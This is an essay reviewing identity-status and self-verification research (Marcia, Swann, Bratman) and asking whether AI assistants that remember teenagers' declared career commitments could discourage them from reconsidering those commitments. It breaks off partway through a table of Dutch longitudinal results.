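# Identity foreclosure and self-verification when AI assistants track young people's declared commitments

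## How young people form an identity, and what a commitment-tracking assistant does

Identity formation is the process by which people work out who they are, what they value and what they will do with their lives. Psychologists regard it as a central task of adolescence and early adulthood. They use the term identity foreclosure when someone commits to an identity without having explored any alternative. Many AI assistants now have persistent memory, which keeps information about a user from one conversation to the next. That information can include a declared commitment, such as "I'm going to be a doctor". An assistant that stores this declaration and takes it into account in later answers might help to entrench an identity that the young person has never examined.

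Suppose a 15-year-old asking for help with her biology homework tells an assistant, "I'm a science person, I'm going to be a doctor." The assistant saves the statement. Over the next two years she asks about chemistry, hospital volunteering and university entrance, and the assistant answers her as a future doctor. At 17 she takes a small part in a school play and starts to wonder about theatre. She hasn't given up on medicine, but she has a doubt that she may follow up or let drop, and the saved statement may affect which she does.

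### Erikson's moratorium and Marcia's four statuses

The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, in *Identity* (1968), described identity as a process that takes place in both the individual and the surrounding culture. Adolescents have to make adult choices before they know much about adult life, and Erikson saw these years as a "psychosocial moratorium", a delay in which a young person "through free role experimentation may find a niche" in society. Apprenticeships were one example. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Identity*, Erikson also believed that America in particular pressed standardized models on its adolescents, above all in finding an occupation. On this view, a girl who announces at 15 that she will be a doctor may be trying on a role, and the moratorium works only if she can give that role up without much difficulty.

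Nobody can observe an identity directly, and Erikson's account gave researchers little to measure. In 1966 the psychologist James Marcia reduced it to two processes that an interviewer can ask about. Exploration means actively questioning different alternatives, and commitment means making a choice and holding to it. Each may be present or absent, which gives the four identity statuses that Verschueren, Rassart and colleagues (2017), in *Identity Statuses throughout Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood*, still take as their starting point. The same student could be in any of them at 17:

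| Status | Explored? | Committed? | The student at 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure | No | Yes | She has meant to be a doctor since childhood, as her mother is, and lets the thought of theatre pass. |
| Moratorium | Yes | No | She joins a youth theatre, questions actors and junior doctors about their work, and cannot yet say which she will choose. |
| Achievement | Yes | Yes | After a serious year of theatre she makes up her mind, for the stage or for medicine. |
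| Diffusion | No | No | She says "doctor" when relatives ask, has stopped studying chemistry, and would try drama school if a friend were applying. |

In three of the four rows she might still type "I'm going to be a doctor". The sentence records a commitment, or the appearance of one, but doesn't show how she arrived at it. Marcia and his fellow psychologist Sally Archer faced the same difficulty when they wrote *Identity Status in Late Adolescents*, their instructions for scoring interviews with 18- to 22-year-olds. They call the genuineness of exploration probably the hardest thing to score, and think a live interviewer who can probe will judge it far better than a questionnaire. A respondent who "thought about" other religions while carrying on exactly as before does not count as having explored. They look for legwork, such as talking to people in several occupations, and for behaviour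 that departs somewhat from the original path.

One of their interviews resembles the running example. A dietetics student, whose mother was a nurse and whose father was a dentist, recalled that in high school she had no set career plan but knew she wanted something "science-oriented". She had once taken a few linguistics courses because she was considering audiology, but then returned to her first interest. She was about 70 percent certain of her present plans and very certain of staying in the health sciences. Marcia and Archer scored her as foreclosed, with a possible element of achievement, because even her detour had stayed within the range of fields her parents had marked out. Although her specific plan had changed more than once, she had kept the same broad description of herself, and it had limited which alternatives she looked at. "I'm a science person" could limit the alternatives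 a young person considers more than "I'm going to be a doctor", although the second sounds like a bigger commitment.

Firmness alone does not distinguish people in foreclosure from people in achievement. Interviewers ask what would happen "if something better came along". People in diffusion readily say they would change, while foreclosed people tend to insist on the vocation they have. Those in achievement admit that they could change and can say under what conditions, but they are also reluctant to do so, and Marcia and Archer count that reluctance as a sign of maturity. An assistant that helped a student stay with a well-examined choice through a bad term would be supporting the kind of commitment Marcia and Archer hoped to find.

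Foreclosure is also neither rare nor a disorder. Verschueren and colleagues pooled questionnaires from 7,906 people aged 14 to 30 in Flanders and grouped the respondents statistically by their answers. About 15% fell into foreclosure and 16% into achievement. (The analysis split diffusion into a carefree and a troubled form, and left a quarter of the sample in an undifferentiated middle group.) Earlier studies they review found high self-esteem and well-being in both committed groups. Marcia and Archer add that a foreclosed person need not do worse in the chosen field, and cite Mozart as an example. They also apply their criteria less strictly to younger adolescents, because they expect most people to first form an identity in late adolescence. An unexplored commitment at 15 is therefore no cause for alarm, and the concern is what happens to it over the following years.

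### The dual-cycle model

Marcia's statuses describe where a person stands at one moment. From 2006 onwards, several research groups proposed dual-cycle models of how people move between statuses. *Dynamics of Identity Development in Adolescence* (Branje, de Moor and colleagues, 2021) reviews a decade of work on these models.

In the first cycle, the student forms a commitment. She explores in breadth, considering several possible futures, and then settles on one. In the Flemish questionnaire, people who explore in breadth agree that "I regularly think over a number of different plans for the future". In the second cycle, which maintains the commitment, she explores it in depth by reading about medical training, spending a day with a doctor and talking her plans over with other people. If medicine seems to suit her, she comes to identify with it, and "future doctor" becomes part of how she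 thinks of herself. If she becomes less certain, she may reconsider, comparing medicine with other possibilities because it no longer satisfies her. This returns her to the first cycle, with theatre now among the options.

A foreclosed student reaches the second cycle without having explored alternatives in the first. Reconsideration then matters more for her than for other students, because it is her way to the alternatives they met at the start. An assistant could affect her in two ways that are easy to confuse. It could answer her many questions about medical school, which would give her material for exploration in depth and might confirm the plan or expose what she dislikes about it. It could also treat the plan as settled whenever she mentioned something else, which could make reconsideration less likely. The same assistant could do both, so a student who is learning a great deal about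 medicine is not necessarily any closer to considering another career.

More exploration can also be unhelpful. Verschueren and colleagues distinguish ruminative exploration, in which people keep returning to the same questions about their future without making progress. It tends to come with worry and indecision. A student who reopened the choice between medicine and theatre every week for a year would be exploring in this way.

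Researchers who use the dual-cycle model treat identity as a continuing process because people can re-examine any commitment, which can lead them back to the beginning. Branje and colleagues note that long education and late entry into work, stable partnerships and family life today can delay a mature identity until well into adulthood. Marcia and Archer had already expected the identity of late adolescence to fit only for a limited time, after which another period of exploration would follow.

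It is less clear whether reconsideration leads to firmer commitments. Branje and colleagues describe a five-year study of Dutch adolescents that compared each person with their own usual level. In years when the adolescents reconsidered more than usual, they were also less committed than usual. In the interpersonal domain, a year of more reconsideration came before a year of stronger commitment, as one would expect from the model. In the educational domain, weaker commitment came first and more reconsideration followed. The evidence that doubt helps to rebuild commitment therefore comes from relationships, not from educational choices such as one between medicine and theatre.

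### Self-verification

Identity status describes how a person came by a commitment, while self-verification concerns how people maintain their self-concept, however they formed it. The social psychologist William Swann used the term for the tendency to seek, evoke and believe feedback that matches one's existing view of oneself, even when that view is unflattering. A student who thinks she is hopeless on stage may trust the friend who agrees more than the teacher who praises her. Self-verification differs from self-enhancement, which is the wish for favourable feedback whether or not it fits. It can occur in any of the four identity statuses. Someone who chose medicine after two years of searching may look for confirmation that she is a science person just as much as someone who never searched. A foreclosed student may have no particular desire for confirmation, and may simply never have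 been prompted by family or school to consider alternatives. Both ideas apply to a student who holds an unexplored self-concept, prefers company that confirms it, and has an assistant that remembers it.

### What the assistant does

A commitment-tracking assistant stores what users declare about who they are or what they will do, and uses those declarations to interpret or answer later requests. An assistant that saved the sentence about becoming a doctor but never used it again would only be keeping a record. An assistant could also have persistent memory without tracking commitments, for example if it remembered only that the student is allergic to peanuts.

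The assistant can use the stored sentence openly or silently. When the student is 16 and asks what to do with her summer, it might suggest a hospital placement and mention that she wants to study medicine, so she can see the connection and object to it. If it instead lists five science programmes without explanation, she cannot tell that a different list was possible. At 17 she asks whether a drama course is worth the time. An assistant with no record of her would have to answer the question as asked or ask why she wants to know. One with the record might explain how acting improves a doctor's manner with patients. That answer is friendly and quite possibly true, but it turns a question about an alternative into a question about the original plan. The assistant could equally use the record to point out that this is the first time in two years she has asked about anything except science, and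 ask whether something has changed, so storing a commitment does not determine which reply she gets.

Chatbot use is common enough among teenagers to make this a practical concern. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published by the Youth AI Safety Institute on 27 October 2026, gives the latest American figures, from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Among teenagers, 77% had used an AI chatbot or companion in their free time at least once, and 47% did so at least weekly. A year earlier, the Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) found that 64% of those aged 13 to 17 reported using chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. The two surveys worded the question differently, so the gap between 64% and 77% is a poor measure of growth.

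Fewer young people ask assistants questions like the 17-year-old's. In a separate March 2026 survey reported in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 54% of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 64% of those aged 16 and 17 had asked AI for advice on decisions about their future or goals. About 15% of all AI users aged 9 to 17 did so weekly or more. When asked whom they would turn to first for such advice, 75% of all respondents named a trusted adult, 14% a friend and 5% a chatbot. However, these surveys measured use of chatbots in general, and a stored commitment could also affect replies to requests unrelated to career advice, such as for a book to read or an essay topic.

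### The question

Would a commitment-tracking assistant make a young person less likely to reopen an unexplored commitment than they otherwise would be?

Reopening a commitment means reconsidering it, in the dual-cycle model's sense, without necessarily giving it up. If the student spends six months finding out what a life in theatre would involve, weighs it against medicine and applies to medical school, she has reopened her commitment and renewed it. Marcia and Archer would score her as having achieved an identity, provided she had really left the first path for a while.

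"Than they otherwise would be" means compared with the same student using an assistant that does not keep a record of her declaration, or using no assistant. Other things may already be keeping her committed to medicine. Her parents may introduce her as the doctor in the family, and her school may have made her drop drama at 16. Marcia and Archer observe that exploration becomes a luxury when jobs are scarce. In the Flemish sample, 26% of people in employment were in the foreclosure group, against 14% of high school students, and Verschueren and colleagues suggest that work offers less room to explore than college does. If the student would never have looked beyond medicine, an assistant that reminds her of it has not reduced her exploration. The effect, if there is one, should be easiest to find among young people who have begun to doubt their commitments and whose surroundings would have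 let them act on their doubts.

Whether medicine is a good choice for her is a separate question. Marcia and Archer tell interviewers to score the process and ignore the content, partly because interviewers with liberal views find it hard to credit a traditional respondent with a mature identity. A change of content proves little in their view, since someone who moves from a Marxism encouraged at home to a firm socialism, without considering much in between, has not explored. By the same reasoning, a student who drops medicine for theatre because her new friends are all actors may be as foreclosed as before, and one who never considers another career may become an excellent and contented doctor. Counting how many would-be doctors become doctors therefore could not show whether an assistant contributes to foreclosure. A more relevant test would be whether students like her, once they start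 to wonder about theatre, look into it less often when an assistant has their earlier declaration on file.

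## The case that assistants could fix an identity too early

Swann's research on self-verification provides the best grounds for thinking that a stored declaration could keep a student from looking into theatre. Swann and his colleagues studied what happens to people's self-concepts when others agree with them, contradict them or expect something different of them. None of this research involved computers, but a commitment-tracking assistant may be able to do all three.

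### How people protect a self-view

The research began with behavioral confirmation, the process by which one person's expectation leads another to behave as expected. In his 1987 review, *Identity Negotiation*, Swann describes how participants became aggressive when their partners expected hostility and sociable when their partners expected an extravert. But some participants resisted the label. Swann concluded that people arrive with their own view of who they are and try to get others to share it, so the two sides negotiate an identity.

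People have several reasons to defend a self-view, even an unflattering one. A stable idea of oneself makes life easier to predict. Someone who knows she is bad at something can avoid situations in which she would fail. Friends also expect a person to keep the identity they know, so a marked change can strain a relationship. A student whose classmates all bring her their chemistry homework has a small reason to remain the science person.

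According to Swann, people protect their self-views partly by choosing company that sees them as they see themselves. In one set of studies, the kind of appraisal people wanted from their friends correlated at 0.65 with the appraisal their friends held. College students were more likely to plan a change of roommate when the roommate saw them differently from how they saw themselves, even if they had a low opinion of themselves and the roommate thought well of them. People also display identity cues, such as clothes, possessions and job titles, to show others how to treat them, and they behave in ways that draw out the reactions they expect. When Swann and Read (1981) led some people who considered themselves dislikable to suspect that a partner liked them, those people went on to elicit especially unfavourable reactions.

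People also protect their self-views through how they attend to, remember and interpret feedback. Swann and Read's participants spent longer reading comments about themselves when they expected the comments to fit their self-view, and they remembered more of the ones that did fit. In other experiments, people thought an evaluator was more perceptive when the evaluation matched their own. They also tended to attribute confirming feedback to their own characteristics and contrary feedback to the person who gave it.

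A commitment-tracking assistant would make much of this easier. A student who types "I'm a science person" displays an identity cue, and if the assistant has persistent memory, she has to display it only once. She doesn't need to look for company that treats her as a scientist, because the assistant already does. Swann observes that inertia keeps people in a relationship once they have entered it, so people tend to stay with those who confirm their view of themselves. Two years of memory could likewise give the student a reason not to switch to an assistant with no memory of her.

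In Swann's account, most self-verification takes no effort, because people spend most of their time with others who already treat them as they expect. They work at getting confirmation only when something makes them question who they are. This can be a contradiction or a decision with far-reaching consequences, and Swann's first example of such a decision is choosing a career. If he is right, the student will look hardest for confirmation at 17, when she has to apply somewhere and has begun to have doubts.

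### What people do when someone mislabels them

In an experiment by Swann and Hill (1982), each participant played a game with a confederate, someone secretly working for the experimenters. The two players took turns as a dominant leader and a submissive helper. During a break, the experimenter asked them to decide who would lead the next set of games. The confederate then remarked that the participant seemed dominant or, in other conditions, submissive.

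Participants who already saw themselves as the confederate described them more or less passively accepted the remark. The others objected strongly. People who thought of themselves as dominant became particularly dominant after the confederate called them submissive, and people who thought of themselves as submissive became especially submissive after being called dominant. The experimenters let only some participants interact with the confederate after this feedback, then asked everyone to rate their own dominance. Those who had been able to answer back changed their self-ratings little compared with those who had not.

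This result partly counts against the worry that assistants could fix an identity too early. People don't automatically accept a wrong description of themselves, and a student who reads "as a future doctor, you'll want to..." can reply that she is no longer sure. But Swann and Hill's participants could dispute the label only because they had heard it. A student can't do the same if the assistant stores a label and uses it without telling her.

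The participants were also defending views of themselves that they held before the study. At 17, the student has no settled view of herself as an actor to defend. When the assistant describes her as a future doctor, it agrees with the older, better established part of her self-concept and overlooks a part that may be a few weeks old.

### Who gives way to a confident interviewer

Some of Swann and Hill's participants resisted more than others. Swann and Ely (1984) suspected that this depended on self-certainty, or how sure a person is of a particular belief about themselves. They chose people who were either sure or unsure of how extraverted they were and had someone interview them. Before the interviews, they gave each interviewer an expectation that contradicted the interviewee's own view, and made some interviewers more certain of it than others.

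In *The self and identity negotiation*, Swann (2005) describes interviewers who had heard that they would meet an extravert and often asked, "Do you like to go to lively parties?" When the interviewer was highly certain, interviewees who were unsure of their self-views generally gave the expected answer, even though it contradicted those views. Interviewees who were sure of their self-views resisted however certain the interviewer was, and eventually changed the interviewers' minds.

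People gave way only when they were unsure and the interviewer was confident. The interviewers swayed them just by asking questions. Almost anyone can remember a party they enjoyed, so an introvert who is asked about one can answer honestly and still sound like an extravert. An assistant invites the same kind of answer when it asks a 17-year-old which medical schools she is considering instead of what she is considering.

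A later experiment by Swann, Pelham and Chidester comes closer to showing that questions can change people's beliefs, rather than just lead them to give an expected answer in an interview. The researchers asked people leading questions about sex roles that encouraged statements slightly more extreme than their own opinions. People who were unsure of their beliefs put up little resistance, and their beliefs moved in the direction of the questions.

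Certainty can also make people resist good news about themselves. In an experiment by Marecek and Mettee (1972), which Swann describes, people with low self-esteem learned that they had succeeded at a task. Those who were unsure of their low opinion of themselves then tried to do well again, but those who were sure of it made an effort to perform poorly.

### How an agreeing partner cancels contrary feedback

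For a laboratory study, Swann and Predmore (1985) recruited couples who had been together for 18 months on average. They focused on one member of each couple, choosing some people with positive self-views and some with negative ones. The partners described these people in private, which let the researchers distinguish partners whose view was close to the person's own from those whose view was rather different.

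The person took a sham personality test and went to a room where the partner or a stranger was waiting. The experimenter brought in false results that contradicted the person's self-view, left the two of them together for five minutes, and returned to measure the self-view again.

People were protected against the false results after five minutes with a partner who saw them as they saw themselves, but not after five minutes with a stranger. Partners who saw them differently gave some protection, but less. Agreeing partners, whom Swann calls "accomplices", protected people with low self-esteem against praise as effectively as they protected people with high self-esteem against criticism.

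The partners protected whatever the person already believed, even when that meant undoing the effect of praise, which they would not have done if they were only trying to cheer people up. An assistant could protect a limiting belief in the same way. If the student had once told it that she was hopeless on stage, and it responded to a good audition by reassuring her that science had always been her real strength, it would help preserve a low opinion of her acting that the audition had just given her reason to doubt.

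### Two routes to a frozen self-concept

These experiments suggest two ways a commitment-tracking assistant might keep a user's self-concept from changing. Which one applies depends on how sure the user is.

For a user who is sure of who they are, the assistant could act like the agreeing partner. Suppose the drama teacher tells the student after the school play that she should think seriously about acting. The student is certain that she is a science person, so she already has a reason to doubt the teacher. When she mentions the remark to the assistant that evening, it replies that the confidence she has gained on stage will help her in medical school interviews, and the remark no longer counts against her plan. The assistant can have this effect without persuading her of anything, as long as she can reach it soon after the remark. She can reach it at any hour, unlike most partners or friends.

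With a user who is unsure, the assistant could act like the confident interviewer in Swann and Ely's study, basing its expectation on something she said at 15, perhaps in passing. It might treat the statement as settled in every reply, although she now has some doubt about it. She has weaker grounds to object than the interviewees did. An introvert mistaken for an extravert can tell herself that the interviewer is wrong, but the student did say that she was going to be a doctor.

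Parents and friends can also hold on to an old picture of her. But they may see her in the play, or notice that she has stopped talking about hospitals, and revise the picture without her telling them. The assistant depends on what she types or shares with it, and she may not type a doubt she has barely put into words.

The same student could move from one of these situations to the other. Marcia and Archer found that foreclosed people tend to insist on the vocation they have, so a foreclosed student is probably sure much of the time, and the assistant can only agree with her. Once she begins to doubt, the assistant's confidence may start to matter. If she goes along with it long enough to become sure again, the assistant will again be agreeing with her, but it will have helped to restore her certainty.

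### Why lasting change needs other people's support

Swann thinks self-concepts can change. He distinguishes a self-image, which belongs to a particular moment or situation and shifts easily, from a self-conception, which is more general and durable. He compares a self-image to a single frame of a film and a self-conception to a composite of all the frames. An evening of feeling like an actor changes the student's self-image but has little effect on the self-conception.

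Swann argues that a lasting change in how people see themselves requires them to reorganise their self-view and others to start giving them feedback that supports it. Often the feedback changes first. When a child becomes an adolescent, or a graduate student joins the faculty, people suddenly treat them differently, and they adjust their self-conceptions to match. If someone tries to change without such support, the people they already know may undo their progress. Swann imagines a talented person with a low opinion of themselves who makes progress with an encouraging therapist, then goes home to an abusive spouse.

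An assistant with a stale profile would not give the student feedback that supports her new identity. She may have joined a youth theatre whose director treats her as an actor, while the assistant keeps suggesting biochemistry podcasts. How much this matters depends on how much of her social contact is with the assistant. If the rest of the cast encourage her and her parents are curious, the podcasts are a minor irritation. But if her parents still introduce her as the doctor in the family, the assistant may be the only place where she could try out the new identity in private, and its suggestions would still reflect the old one.

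Swann's argument about support is more an objection to outdated profiles than to memory itself. An assistant that promptly updated its record could be among the first to treat her as someone who might act. An assistant with no record of her would support neither identity until she mentioned it.

### An echo mistaken for evidence

An assistant could also make a user more certain without giving her any new reason. In an invented example, a student is 60% confident that medicine is right for her, which gives odds of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, she should multiply these odds by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

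Over several months the assistant tells her five times that she is a natural future doctor. She treats each remark as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as though five careers advisers had met her separately and each formed a mildly favourable view.

| Remarks so far | Odds that medicine is right for her | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 2 | 3.38 | 77% |
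| 3 | 5.06 | 84% |
| 4 | 7.59 | 88% |
| 5 | 11.39 | 92% |

She is wrong to count the remarks as evidence. The assistant is repeating a sentence she typed at 15, and it would have made the same remarks whether or not medicine suited her. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her confidence should stay at 60% however many remarks the assistant makes.

The extra certainty would also make later, genuine evidence less likely to change her mind. Suppose she spends a week in a hospital and dislikes it, and that she is three times as likely to dislike it if medicine is wrong for her as if it is right. If she started at 60% confidence, she should fall to 33%, which would give her good reason to look at alternatives. If she started at 92%, she should fall only to 79%, and she might blame the ward.

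Most people would discount a repeated remark to some extent. But even if a student gave each repeat a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, five of them would raise her confidence from 60% to 71%. Swann's research suggests that the discounting may be incomplete, since his participants thought they could learn more about themselves from confirming information than from contrary information. People also tend to credit confirming feedback to themselves, which would make matters worse. A student who reads that she has always had a scientific mind may take this as an observation about her mind, when the assistant is only repeating a sentence it saved. She would more easily recognise her own words if the assistant wrote, "You told me two years ago that you were a science person."

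### "Robotoid humanness"

Selcen Ozturkcan of Linnaeus University in Sweden and colleagues in Britain and Denmark describe a similar loop in theoretical terms in *Robotoid humanness: when selfhood becomes machine-legible*, published in *AI & Society* on 19 August 2026. They use "robotoid humanness" to mean a two-way process in which machines become more like people and people adapt themselves to machines. The paper is mainly about customer service in shops, hotels, tourism and healthcare, according to Christian Daily International's *Does interacting with AI make people act more like robots?* (2026).

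Ozturkcan describes the process in the University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*. The customer acts, the robot responds, and with repeated exposure the customer internalises the exchange. Machine learning amplifies this by adjusting the robot's behaviour to the individual. People tend to imitate those they interact with, often without noticing, so the customer and the robot may come to reflect each other. According to the article, repeated exposure to this kind of feedback can also produce confirmation bias.

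Their account comes closest to describing the echo problem when they compare machines with human company. "Where human interlocutors furnish heterogeneous and contestable evidence, algorithmic feedback is engineered to converge," they write, in a passage quoted in Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026). A teacher, a cousin and a youth theatre director will form somewhat different views of the student, and where they agree, she has some evidence that they are right. Replies that all draw on one stored profile will agree even if the profile is wrong.

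The paper names three conditions that would strengthen the process. The first is that systems increasingly anticipate what people want and so steer them towards a future that resembles their past, which leaves less room for choice. This is nearly the same as the worry about stored commitments. The second is that people let AI write their applications and profiles, and the third is that they mistake affirmation on demand for a real relationship. Inci Toral-Manson, a co-author, told Nautilus that the most vulnerable people include the very young, the lonely and the unwell. She expects the effect in someone who talks to a chatbot every night about their day, but not in someone who asks it 20 questions a day about train times. A stored commitment could work differently, since it might change the answer even to a practical question about summer courses.

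Ozturkcan and colleagues also describe a different motive from Swann's. In their account, people become clearer and more predictable because a machine responds best to that version of them, whereas in Swann's, people hold on to a self-view because they need to know what to expect from the world. Both motives would apply to a student who stopped mentioning theatre because the assistant gave fuller answers about medicine. But a student could learn to write tidy prompts and still be open to many different futures.

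The paper adds a hypothesis but no data. Nield (2026), in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*, points out that the team ran no tests on people. The university's announcement overstates the work by saying that the research "has found" effects on consumers' self-perception. The researchers propose experiments to measure whether people express themselves more clearly, consistently and predictably over repeated conversations with AI, and they predict the largest changes with the most human-like systems. Such experiments could reveal adaptation to a machine, but they would be a poor test of foreclosure, because a student who had explored theatre thoroughly and then settled on medicine might also describe herself more consistently than before.

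The authors fear that society will come to accept "reduced personhood" as normal. In an earlier doctoral thesis on AI personalisation in fashion, Onitiu argued for a legal remedy for this kind of harm, a "right to not be reduced". It would be part of a broader reading of the right to privacy that would cover how people perceive themselves. Applied to assistants, such a right might give the student grounds to object when a system treats her as no more than her profile.

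### How far the experiments reach

The three experiments from the 1980s used adults, human partners and short encounters. An interviewee may go along with a confident interviewer partly out of politeness, or because contradicting someone face to face is uncomfortable. A 17-year-old alone with her phone feels less of that pressure. She can ignore the assistant, close the conversation or tell it that it is wrong without hurting anyone's feelings. Swann's two reviews report the direction of the three results but not the sample sizes or effect sizes, so we can't use them to estimate how large an assistant's effect might be.

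The student may not care what software makes of her. Swann reports that people seek confirmation more from evaluators they find credible, and that credibility can take time to build. He and two colleagues followed the employment of 7,758 college students. Those with low self-esteem tended to stay in jobs where their pay was flat and leave jobs where it was rising, but this pattern appeared only after 24 months. Swann's explanation is that by then they felt their employer should have known them better than to pay them so well. By analogy, a student could come to see an assistant as a good judge of her after it has helped with her homework for two years. The analogy is loose, because an employer has watched the person work, while an assistant may have little more than her own statements.

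The replication record is strongest for a related finding, that people with negative self-views seek negative feedback and partners who view them negatively. Swann counts over a dozen replications of it, in different laboratories and with different methods. He names five as examples, and he was an author of four. These studies support his claim that people choose company that confirms their self-views, but they do not repeat the experiments with the game, the interview and the couples. For those experiments, the support in his reviews comes from his own studies with related designs. For example, Swann and Read's experiment on likability produced a pattern similar to Swann and Hill's on dominance, and the leading questions about sex roles again moved people who were unsure.

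One experiment suggests that a casual conversation with an assistant may not engage self-verification. Swann and three colleagues (1990) had people choose an interaction partner while the experimenter rushed them or while they rehearsed a phone number. Under those conditions, even people with negative self-views preferred the partner who thought well of them. They preferred the unfavourable partner only when they had enough attention to compare the partner's opinion with their own. Similarly, a student who half-reads a reply calling her a "future doctor" may simply enjoy the compliment. The label is flattering as well as familiar, so self-enhancement could lead her to welcome it without any wish to have her self-view confirmed. The assistant could still fix her identity too early if the compliment keeps bringing her back to medicine.

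An assistant that overdid its agreement might even loosen a commitment. In the experiment with leading questions about sex roles, people who were sure of their beliefs resisted a more extreme version of them and moved away from it. Swann reports that a follow-up study replicated the result. If an assistant keeps congratulating a student who is firmly set on medicine on her lifelong devotion to it, she may reply that she has other interests, and then notice that this is true. To act like the agreeing partner, the assistant would have to describe her about as she describes herself.

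Swann's evidence from outside the laboratory bears most directly on the idea of the assistant as a confident interviewer. McNulty and Swann (1994) followed college students over a semester and found that they tended to bring their roommates to see them as they saw themselves. This tendency was stronger than their tendency to adopt their roommates' first impressions of them. Business students in study groups showed the same pattern over a semester. Over months of ordinary contact, then, people usually won the negotiation, whereas some of Swann and Ely's interviewees had lost it within a single interview. But the roommates changed their minds because they lived with the students and saw how they behaved. The student with the doubt about theatre could expect the same result only if her assistant revised its record when she began to behave differently.

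## The case for holding on to declared commitments

The case for holding on to commitments is that people should keep the plans they have good reason to keep, even in weeks when they don't feel like it. This is more selective than what Swann's participants did, which was to defend their self-views whether or not those views did them any good. Some weeks, a student who means to study medicine will find chemistry dull, and a friend's gap year will sound better. An assistant that remembers her plan might help her through those weeks, while one that acts on each request without considering the plan might help her give up something she still wants.

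### Plans and when to reopen them

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that intentions work differently from desires. Someone who merely wants to study medicine can keep weighing it against everything else she wants, while someone who intends to study medicine treats the question as settled and reasons from there. She has to work out the means, such as which subjects to keep, and rules out options that clash with the plan, such as a summer job that overlaps with a hospital placement. Her plan starts out partial, and she fills in the details as she goes.

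People need such plans because their time and attention are limited. Nobody can work out the best course of action afresh every morning, and many worthwhile things take years of steps that are only useful together. Two years of extra chemistry do little for a student who gives up on medicine just before she would have applied. Constant rethinking is especially harmful when neither option is clearly better. A student who has good reasons for both medicine and theatre and chooses again every month may finish neither, although each choice was sensible when she made it.

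A plan can therefore help only if it resists reconsideration to some degree. Bratman thinks a habit of reconsidering plans in some circumstances and not in others is reasonable if it serves the person's aims over the long run, though he gives no formula for when to reopen a plan. So it can be reasonable to stick to a plan even when rethinking it would have turned out better. A student with a sensible habit would not reconsider her medical plan after a dull lesson, but she would if she learned something important that she had not foreseen, especially if a lot depended on the decision and she had time to think.

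Temptation is a harder case, because the person's own preferences shift for a while. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman imagines Ann, who likes to read after dinner and knows that a second beer would spoil her concentration. Before dinner she prefers to have one beer and read, but after the first beer she prefers to have another. Bratman proposes that Ann has reason to keep to one beer if, at the end of the evening, she would be glad she had and would regret having given in. A student who wants to drop chemistry the night before a test is in much the same position. A student who wants to drop it after a term in a youth theatre may not be, since she could still want to act a year later and not regret trying.

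### Commitments about what counts as a reason

Some commitments concern how to deliberate. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman calls these self-governing policies, meaning standing commitments to treat certain desires as reasons, or to refuse to. A student might decide that envy of her friends' free evenings will not count as a reason to change her subjects, even though she will still feel it.

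Bratman thinks such policies can speak for the person in a way that a passing desire can't. He draws on a tradition going back to John Locke, in which psychological ties such as memory and intention make someone the same person over time. A self-governing policy helps create those ties, because when the student relies on it in March and again in November, her actions in both months belong to one effort. He adds that the policy speaks for her only if she is satisfied with it, which means roughly that none of her other self-governing policies challenges it.

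The things a student tells an assistant differ a good deal in how close they come to a self-governing policy. "I'm a science person" describes her but doesn't express a decision. "I'm going to be a doctor" may express an intention, but it may also be a prediction or a hope. "I've decided that one bad term is no reason to drop chemistry" comes much closer.

Suppose she has told an assistant about that last decision. In February, after a poor mark, she asks it to draft an email dropping chemistry. In April, she asks for help applying to a medical summer school that requires chemistry. An assistant with no record of her decision would help with both requests, each time serving whichever desire was strongest that day. With the record, it could mention her decision before drafting the email and ask whether it still stands. She could still send the email, but she would be knowingly overruling her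 own policy. Defenders of commitment see this as respect for her autonomy, because it gives weight to what she decided as well as to what she wants at the moment.

### How committed young people fare

Bratman's argument is about agents in general. Developmental psychologists have studied whether commitment is good for young people in particular. In the largest single survey cited here, *Examining the Light and Dark Sides of Emerging Adults’ Identity*, Seth Schwartz and colleagues (2011) gave questionnaires to 9,034 students at 30 American universities, with an average age just under 20. They measured exploration and commitment, grouped the students by their answers, and compared the groups on good and poor psychological functioning and on health-endangering behaviour. All four of Marcia's statuses emerged, along with carefree diffusion and an undifferentiated group, and the comparisons supported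 the validity of these groupings. The students answered only once, however, so we can't tell from the differences between groups whether commitment improves people's lives or whether people who are doing well find it easier to commit.

Research links foreclosure to both benefits and drawbacks. According to the literature review in *Dimensions of Identity and Subjective Quality of Life in Adolescents*, foreclosed people tend to be conscientious, agreeable and high in well-being, but also more authoritarian and with little tolerance for information that threatens their beliefs or values. People in moratorium are more anxious, have more conflict with their parents and report lower well-being, though they also think more creatively. Parents who want their teenager to be calm therefore have a reason to prefer foreclosure to moratorium.

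*Daily Identity Dynamics in Adolescence Shaping Identity in Emerging Adulthood* (Becht, Nelemans and colleagues, 2021) reports on a Dutch project that followed 494 people from age 13 to 24, long enough to show where early doubt led. In the first five years, participants answered short daily questions on up to 75 school days. The researchers measured commitment by asking whether participants had felt confident about themselves that day because of their school or best friend, and reconsideration by asking whether they had felt it would be better to look for a different school or best friend. From age 18, participants filled in a longer questionnaire every year or two, and the researchers sorted them into three paths.

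| Path from 18 to 24 | Friendship | Education | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 16% | 15% | Weak commitment, a lot of reconsideration |
| Achievement | 11% | 39% | The strongest commitment, closely examined, with very little reconsideration |
| Closure | 73% | 46% | Moderate to fairly strong commitment, less closely examined, with little reconsideration |

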